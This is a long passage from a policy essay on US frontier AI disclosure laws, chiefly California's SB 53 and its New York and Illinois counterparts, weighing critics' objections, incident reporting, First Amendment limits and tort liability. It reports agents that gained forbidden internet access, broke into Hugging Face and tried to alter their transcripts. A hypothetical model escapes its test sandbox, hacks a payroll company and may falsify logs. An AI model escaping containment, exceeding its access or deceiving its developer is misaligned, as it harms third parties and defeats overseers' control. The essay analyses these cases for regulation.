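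This reasoning assumes a human wrongdoer who hides the context from the model. The July attack on Hugging Face involved no such person. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack happened during internal security tests, and the main cause was an unreleased research model. The models gained internet access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. A law that covered only products and their customers would not have applied to any of this.

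The incident also counts against the 2025 essay's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. It counts against the essay's claim that organisations will give a system consequential powers only after it has proved reliable with smaller ones, because these agents took access that nobody had given them.

Other facts fit the critics' view better. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the incident involved a whole agent system, including tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring. The same model could not have broken into anything without those tools and connections, and OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face also defended itself with another developer's AI model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Safety did therefore depend on context, but that context was OpenAI's own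 laboratory, which only OpenAI could have made safer beforehand.

Lawmakers can regulate both AI models and their uses. An essay in Lawfare notes that American aviation law takes both approaches. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how mechanics maintain it and where it may land. For AI, this would mean rules for customers as well as for how developers test and contain their systems. The critics are right that neither kind of rule can replace the other.

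### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They argued that people and corporations cause these harms, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, likewise sees the main danger as the power of a few large technology companies.

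A milder version of this case concerns priorities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but says more urgent harms should come first, especially while researchers have limited resources.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

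The study is good evidence that the public can hold both worries at once. It doesn't show whether Congress can, because a legislature has limited time and few expert staff, while survey participants give up nothing by expressing both worries. Some evidence from the states is encouraging. According to the 2025 essay, state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, the same year that California was fighting over a bill on catastrophic risk. AI bills in general have stalled in Congress, so it is hard to blame the delay on concern about extinction in particular.

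The distraction objection is therefore more persuasive as a criticism of what a law covers than as a reason not to have one. People will learn very little about biased hiring software or fraud from a statute limited to catastrophic risk. Congress could fix this by adding other duties or passing a second law.

### Whether the alarm serves the companies

Some investors suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI start-ups, argued this in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an old story from economics about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared people who sincerely worry about AI to the Baptists, and AI executives to the bootleggers, because the executives would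 profit if the government let only a few approved companies sell AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

*AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. An expensive AI licence would favour large companies even if nobody lied and lawmakers cared only about safety, because start-ups have less revenue to pay for it.

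How far the charge of regulatory capture applies depends on the rule. Bills that exempt smaller companies, as the June draft did, put the burden on the incumbents. Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that self-interested companies were among the opponents of California's 2024 bill. The charge is a good reason to read a bill's exemptions and licensing rules closely, but it is little help in judging how dangerous AI is, since a company can have a selfish motive for giving a true warning. Hinton and Bengio share the concern about existential risk, and they do not run AI companies that a licence would protect.

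Trump went further and denied the danger. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over "the entire internet". Two days later, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he also called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy". The same day, he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him, "The robots will not be taking over," according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). Huang, whose company earns its money by selling chips to AI companies, also thinks people overstate the risks.

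Trump's reasons concerned power and money more than how AI works. According to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*, he said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, that China would benefit if America held back, and that AI would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. Vice President JD Vance told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg for regulation, and compared their request to a Trojan horse.

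Trump's and Vance's suspicions are hard to reconcile. Trump said strong regulation would bankrupt the companies that asked for it, while Vance implied that they had something to gain. "Hoax" is also the wrong word for a sincere belief, and hundreds of researchers told AI Impacts in a survey that they saw a substantial risk. The alarm could still be false, since sincere people can be mistaken. But to show that it is false, Trump would have to explain why people will keep control of more capable systems, and neither the government's legal powers nor competition with China is relevant to that.

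His administration has also treated some models as dangerous. Trump claimed in the same posts to have stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had earlier temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. About two weeks later he signed the White House accord.

### What the critics would do instead

The critics' alternatives range from almost no new law to a lot. *Radical Optionality* describes the position of Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who favours "permissionless innovation", under which the government would enforce existing law and help the industry develop voluntary standards. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, similarly emphasises the ethical norms that professional bodies develop. Andreessen wanted open-source developers and companies of every size to build AI as freely as they could. None of these proposals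 depends on compulsory disclosure about catastrophic risk. Trump also prefers self-policing, although his task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

Narayanan and Kapoor want government to do much more. In their 2025 essay, they recommend research funding, early warning systems, stronger technical defences and legal protection for whistleblowers. They generally prefer regulating how AI is used to regulating how it is developed, but they make an explicit exception for transparency requirements, calling transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. They also support mandatory reporting of harmful incidents. In their May 2026 essay, they write that people who think AI is normal and people who don't agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and complain that the federal government has done nothing concrete about them. They can support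 these measures without believing any estimate of extinction risk, because published evidence is useful whether it reveals a serious danger or shows that people had exaggerated one.

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors also asked for compulsory transparency in 2023, but they wanted companies to document their training data and model design, and to make clear when media is synthetic. Frontier AI bills mostly require plans to prevent catastrophes. Even if all these critics accepted the principle of disclosure, some might therefore still oppose a bill over what it makes companies disclose.

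## What disclosure laws require of AI developers

California's SB 53 is the clearest example of what a disclosure law makes companies reveal. It has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have largely copied it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had earlier written a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". That description is fair, though a few of the law's duties are quite specific, and a lot depends on how it defines an incident.

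### Whom SB 53 covers

Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a general-purpose model that will use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its original run and 3 × 10^25 on further training qualifies. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

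Most of SB 53's duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and face no fine under the law for failing to report a critical safety incident.

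The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than its thresholds for casualties and damage suggest. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
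- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a military operation that used a frontier model could kill hundreds of people without meeting it. It also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold.

### From training to internal use

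Suppose Alder, an imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue last year, starts training a frontier model in January. Its staff begin using the model in May, test its hacking skills in July and release it in October.

By January, Alder must have a safety framework on its website. The framework has to explain how Alder decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, and how it reviews those precautions before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, Alder's response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. Finally, it must describe how Alder draws on national and international standards, how its managers make sure staff follow the framework, and when Alder will update it. Alder has to review the framework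 at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Alder does not have to tell the public or the state that it has started training, how large the model will be, or what it expects the model to be able to do.

In May, Alder's engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. The law's main publication duty applies when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party, so Alder still has nothing new to publish. But it must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule Alder chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for confidential submissions. Officials must limit access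 to colleagues who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

This duty is important to anyone worried about loss of control because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. However, the state gets only a summary, and only of assessments Alder has made. If Alder's framework promised to assess internal risks, Alder could not stop assessing them, but it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them.

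### Whether a break-in must be reported

In July, Alder tests the model on computers that are supposed to be isolated. The model finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a payroll company's network and copies its files. The payroll company spends $20 million cleaning up, and nobody is hurt. Alder must report this to California only if it was a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident.

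One category is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury. Alder's model took payroll files rather than weights. Even the theft of Alder's own weights would count only if someone died or was injured as a result.

Developers must also report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. Alder did lose control, but nobody was injured. If the model had broken into a hospital and patients had been hurt as a result, Alder would have had to report it.

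The law also covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The definition includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but the risk must be of at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, and $20 million is a fiftieth of that dollar threshold. A prosecutor might argue that the risk had materialised in a mild form, because the text sets no separate minimum for the harm. The narrower reading, that the harm itself must reach one of the thresholds, seems more natural.

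That leaves deception, which has several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, and it must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Tricking the payroll company's login page does not count, because the payroll company isn't the developer. Using a network connection that Alder forgot to close would defeat Alder's controls without deceiving anyone. The model would meet these two conditions if it disguised its traffic or altered its logs to hide its activity from Alder's staff.

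The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Alder designed its test to elicit hacking, not lies to its staff, so this exception probably would not apply. Alder's lawyers could argue, however, that a hacking test invites a model to get around barriers. Finally, the model must behave in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law gives no baseline for the increase, and Alder makes the first judgement about whether the behaviour meets this standard.

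So Alder probably need not report the break-in alone, but probably must report it if the model also falsified its logs. (The deception clause is also the most relevant one for the Hugging Face attack, during which OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their transcripts.) This is a strange place to draw the line, because a legislature would want to hear about a warning sign like an AI system escaping its developer's control and attacking another company, whether or not the system lied.

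If the incident qualifies, Alder has 15 days from discovering it to file a report with the date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, Alder must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public sees neither report. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. SB 53 does not require Alder to warn the payroll company, although other laws might.

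An employee could still tell the state about a break-in that Alder did not have to report. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself does not protect them if they go to the press. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

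### What the public learns at release

Alder must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model in October. The report must include basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Because Alder is a large developer, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary of the training data.

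Alder does not have to publish the full tests or their raw results. It is less clear whether it must mention the July break-in. If the test was part of an assessment under its framework, an honest summary of the results would probably include it. Alder could not write that its models had never escaped a test environment, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

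The company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For example, if Alder's report describes a method for making its model refuse questions about pathogens, Alder could remove details that would help a competitor copy the method or a terrorist defeat it. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

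Some redactions are sensible, since publishing instructions for bypassing a safeguard would make people less safe. But the same rule lets a company hide embarrassing results by claiming commercial secrecy. Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance, and the law sets out no procedure for officials to inspect the unredacted text. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

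### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

Alder does not need permission at any point in the year. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, requires no particular test, and gives no official the power to delay a release. If Alder found that its model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could still release the model, as long as its framework allowed this and its transparency report summarised the finding truthfully. It might, however, worry about lawsuits and its reputation.

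California law requires large developers, including Alder, to follow their own frameworks. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.05% for Alder.

A developer faces no such penalty for writing a weak framework. Suppose Alder promises to have outside biologists test every model before release, while a rival promises only to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both skip the biologists, only Alder has broken the law. A large developer must address every required subject, but it can do so vaguely. Unless customers, investors or the public reward firm commitments, the safest legal strategy is to make few of them.

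A company can also change its promises. SB 53 appears to let Alder drop the biologists from its framework, release the model, and publish the revised framework up to 30 days later. A court might reject such an obvious evasion, particularly if Alder had left the old framework on its website. Either way, Alder would eventually have to explain the change publicly, which it would not have to do if the promise were purely voluntary.

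The legislature seems to have understood these limits. In its findings, it describes the aim as more transparency and adds that safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as using the same core template.

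The table compares the final text of SB 53 with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Describe the developer's approach to ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten | As in California, but from January 2028 |
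| Transparency report | By the time of release | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
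| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws cover the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so Alder still would not have to report the plain break-in if it moved to New York, though it would have less time to report incidents that qualify. The laws also allow the same redactions. Illinois adds an annual audit, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

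A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement of ownership, which lists owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement is a little like licensing, but neither law makes the statement depend on whether the model is safe. A more significant difference is that New York's regulator can write new rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could demand more information without passing another statute.

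### How far the First Amendment allows compelled disclosure

A law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. The result depends heavily on how strictly a court reviews the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) distinguishes three standards, including strict scrutiny and an intermediate test for commercial speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under the intermediate test, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* case, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

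The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisement that promised clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention court costs. It lets the government require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test.

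Courts have become less willing to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, which covers required disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres give people information about services including abortion, a subject the Court considered controversial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked two more California laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them.

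The closest parallel to a published AI risk assessment comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws on 9 November 2026. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that two of the three judges let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. These were facts relevant to investors, and the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny. But the court found that a duty to report climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional, because it forced companies to make predictive and subjective judgements. It also rejected a duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, because these had too little to do with the company's own transactions.

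xAI has already challenged an AI disclosure law in the same court, arguing that AB 2013, the training data law, compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that it probably regulated commercial speech because the disclosures help people choose between models, according to his order as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). xAI's trade secret claim failed at that stage because the company hadn't identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

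California's victory was provisional. Bernal used the *Central Hudson* test rather than the lenient one, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim. But the appeal judges appeared sceptical of the company's case at a hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding other disclosure laws, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

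These cases suggest that some parts of SB 53 are easier to defend in court than others. A model's release date, its intended uses and whether outsiders helped to test it are all facts about a product. The requirement to publish an existing safety policy is probably also defensible, since the judges in the social media case suggested that a state could require companies to disclose existing moderation policies. Incident reports mostly concern events that have already happened, though the developer must also judge whether an incident increased catastrophic risk.

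Summaries of catastrophic risk are harder to defend because, like the climate-risk reports, they involve predictions about uncertain future harm. California could answer that the danger comes from the developer's own product, and that SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds instead of adopting the state's view of what is dangerous. It is hard to say which argument a court would find more persuasive.

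Congress would face the same constitutional problem, though other appeals courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts connected to the product rather than judgements. That is easy for training data, but it would leave out a developer's judgement of how dangerous its model might become, which is some of the most useful information the developer has. Congress could instead make every developer run the same test and publish the score. This would be easier to defend as a factual disclosure and would let people compare companies, but the government would have to choose the test, which SB 53 leaves to the developers.

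## The case for starting with disclosure

People who favour disclosure laws know that these laws let developers decide how safe to be. They think this is right for now, because a legislature that set the level of safety itself would probably get it wrong. People who disagree about much else in AI policy have accepted this argument. They include Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump administration and distrusts regulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly.

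### Why begin with information

To write a good safety standard, a government has to know which abilities make a model dangerous, how to test for them, and which precautions work. Companies know more than officials do, but even they are unsure. If Congress had written a standard in 2023, it would probably have focused on chatbots that answer dangerous questions. A developer could have met that standard and still run the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

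The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that early precautions may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if AI suddenly improves. Advocates see disclosure as a way out of this dilemma because governments can require it now and it produces the missing evidence.

They add that disclosure puts little burden on companies. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (October 2025), Ball points out that most frontier developers already write safety frameworks. A law requiring these frameworks would therefore change very little, though it would stop companies from quietly abandoning the practice and make any company that had never published one start. But the disclosures that burden companies least are likely to be the ones that add the least information. In the Office of Representative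 Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), three House members who want companies to reveal more about their training data and testing complain that this information is generally not public. Companies would probably resist disclosing it more than they would resist having to publish a safety policy already on their websites.

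Advocates also share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. A large danger is easier to demonstrate than a small one, though. A model that helps a tester design a pathogen clearly has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. One alarming report should therefore change people's minds more than one reassuring report.

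Publication also lets the state enforce a company's promises. SB 53, for example, fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A disclosure law is also fairly easy to revise, since Congress could add a question to a form without making anyone redesign a model. A licensing system could be harder to change because companies that had paid for a licence would have a reason to defend it.

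The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 defined a critical safety incident to include any loss of control that damaged property and any theft of model weights. The imaginary Alder would have had to report its model's break-in at the payroll company under that version, but probably would not under the final one. Changing a few words would fix this, but the example also shows a weakness in the argument for starting with disclosure. Legislators who know too little to write a safety standard may also know too little to ask for the right information.

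### From a magazine article to a Senate bill

Ball and Kokotajlo set out their joint proposal in *Time* in October 2024. They called for whistleblower protections and wanted developers to publish the goals they train their models to pursue and their arguments that the models are safe. Companies would also tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in the laboratory. The proposal is now mostly of historical interest because California has adopted versions of several of its ideas. The state has not adopted early public notice of new capabilities, which would do the most to reveal what companies are building before they release it.

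A month earlier, Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. The group recommended transparency along with outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so its report only weakly supports the view that publication is enough by itself.

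Anthropic published a transparency proposal in July 2025. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and would make it illegal to lie about whether they were following the framework. Anthropic described this as an interim step while governments and researchers worked out better standards, and in 2026 it asked for more. Also in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan and the leaders of California's expert group, argued in *Science* that AI policy should produce evidence as well as respond to it. They saw the shortage of evidence as a reason to require disclosure now.

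Ball (2025) turned the idea into a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework, including its criteria for halting training or release. This spending test covers some companies that SB 53's revenue test misses. Ball's example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence. Developers that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, and whose products minors might foreseeably use, would also have to publish a "model spec" explaining how they want their models to behave.

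The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, would enforce Ball's statute. The draft does not expressly require companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so the FTC would probably have to argue that a company that broke its promises had deceived the public. The draft also has no equivalent of SB 53's report on each new model's catastrophic risks. In exchange for the duties it places on developers, the statute would bar states from imposing several kinds of rules on them for three years, including disclosure rules. Ball calls transparency a modest requirement in return for that protection.

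Two bipartisan disclosure bills followed in 2026. Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, the FTC would decide what developers must publish about each model's training data, computing power and purposes. Developers would also have to explain what precautions their models have for sensitive subjects, such as hiring and biological weapons. The bill exempts fully open-source models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that AI companies want Congress to set a single disclosure rule so they don't have to follow a different one in each state.

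The Senate measure, the AI Systems Transparency Act, has four sponsors: Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 24 September 2026). Companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent models from "operating dangerously", according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. They would have to update this information whenever they released a new model or substantially changed an old one. The bill covers open models, and the FTC would enforce it.

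This bill is much closer to consumer protection than SB 53 is. How much it would help with existential risk depends largely on what "operating dangerously" covers and whether companies must disclose anything about models they use only internally. As of early December, Congress has not passed the bill, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. Its political prospects are better than those of most AI bills. If all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported it, Britt and Lankford would bring the total to 58, two votes short of overcoming a filibuster.

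Some of its supporters see disclosure as a first step. Schatz has also joined two other Democrats in introducing a bill for stronger federal oversight, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the House bill in March, according to Capitol Releases. In September the group signed a letter to Senate leaders arguing that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). The signatories were mainly criticising voluntary transparency, but they wanted the government to set safety standards as well as require information.

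### Who would read the disclosures

Publishing a document lowers risk only if somebody reads it and does something that changes a developer's behaviour. Advocates of disclosure have in mind several kinds of reader, some much better placed than others to reduce existential risk.

Politicians mention customers more than any other readers of disclosures. In letters to eight AI companies in December 2025, the four senators behind the Senate bill compared reports on AI models to nutrition labels (Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025)). But a nutrition label works because the person who reads it also eats the food. A hospital might refuse to buy a model that gives bad medical advice, since its own patients would suffer. It has much less reason to refuse a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen, because almost all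 of that risk falls on other people. A report that a model is excellent at hacking may even attract some buyers.

Investors have more power, since they can replace a board or refuse to fund the next model. But a danger to the public matters to them financially only if it could cost the company money. Investors can learn from disclosures that the company may be sued, but disclosure can't make them pay for harm if no court will hold the company liable.

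Staff understand the documents better than either group, and developers can't easily replace their best researchers. Staff may already know about the danger, but a published framework gives them a standard to hold their managers to. In California, safety staff can also report a broken promise to the state without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. This works only if the framework contains a promise specific enough that someone can tell when the company breaks it.

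Disclosure lets rival developers and outside researchers compare companies. If Alder explains how it caught an agent altering its logs, another developer can copy the method. If four companies hire outside biologists to test their models and a fifth does not, journalists can ask the fifth why. Comparison might also encourage a careful company to do less, once it learns that its competitors have done less without consequences. Companies are also hard to compare when they use different tests, as SB 53 allows. Under the House bill, the FTC could in principle make their disclosures more uniform.

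For existential risk, disclosure is probably most valuable as an early warning to the government, because officials could learn about a dangerous model before its developer releases it. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is considering a similar duty in her revision of the FRONTIER Act. If AI started to speed up AI research dramatically, these disclosures might be the first evidence anyone outside the companies received.

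Officials could respond to such a warning by telling hospitals and power companies to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack, pressuring the developer, or asking Congress for emergency legislation. A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. But under a law that required only disclosure, nobody could order the company to stop. The government would also need experts who could understand a technical report within days, and the Commerce Department's small testing centre might struggle to do that.

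Disclosure can also provide evidence for later rules, though this is its slowest use. After a few years of incident reports, regulators might learn that one method of isolating agents fails repeatedly while another rarely does, and require the better one. They would also need to know how often developers use each method, because ten escapes in a thousand tests would be alarming but ten in a billion might not be. Researchers outside government would have a harder time. California's annual summary of incidents will not identify the companies, so these researchers could not match failures to the safety frameworks meant to prevent them.

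Gathering evidence in this way makes sense only if dangerous abilities develop more slowly than Congress legislates.

### Whether the courts can supply the penalty

Ball answers the complaint that disclosure is too weak by pointing to existing liability law. People injured by AI can already sue for damages under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Federal law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but Ball argues that AI companies generally don't have this protection. He therefore thinks Congress doesn't need to pass a new law to hold them accountable, at least for the next few years. His draft statute describes tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, as better suited to fast-changing technology than fixed rules or licences.

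Disclosure and liability could strengthen each other. To win a negligence case against Alder, the payroll company would have to show that Alder failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. If Alder had published a promise to isolate its models during tests and then left a network connection open, the promise would be good evidence of what Alder considered careful. Other developers' frameworks could also help a court decide what counts as reasonable care.

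Ball's draft would also tell judges to consider how a developer distributed a model and who had "material control" when it caused harm. Alder was running the model on its own computers, so the case against it would be fairly simple. It would be much harder to sue a developer whose model a criminal had downloaded and modified.

The biggest problem with relying on the courts is that the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours using liability to reduce AI risk, addresses this in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

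Suppose, for example, that a weakness in a release has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $50 million accident instead. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would average only $500,000 per release, which gives the company little reason to spend much on prevention. To make the company face the expected cost of the catastrophe as well, a court would divide $1 billion by the 1-in-100 chance of the smaller accident and add the result, $100 billion, in punitive damages whenever that accident happened.

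This solution is clever but would be hard to apply. The court would have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, which is the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify. If its estimate were ten times too high, the damages would be too. Many companies could not pay $100 billion. The award would also be 2,000 times the actual loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself, there would be no earlier case in which to award anything.

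Weil recognises that courts may not be able to do all this alone, and he also supports compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Insurers would have good reason to read a developer's disclosures closely and charge more for a dangerous model. But if the law barred a company from training a model without insurance, and no insurer would sell it a policy, the rule would work much like a licensing system run by insurers. Liability strong enough to deter a catastrophe might therefore be much heavier regulation than Ball has in mind.

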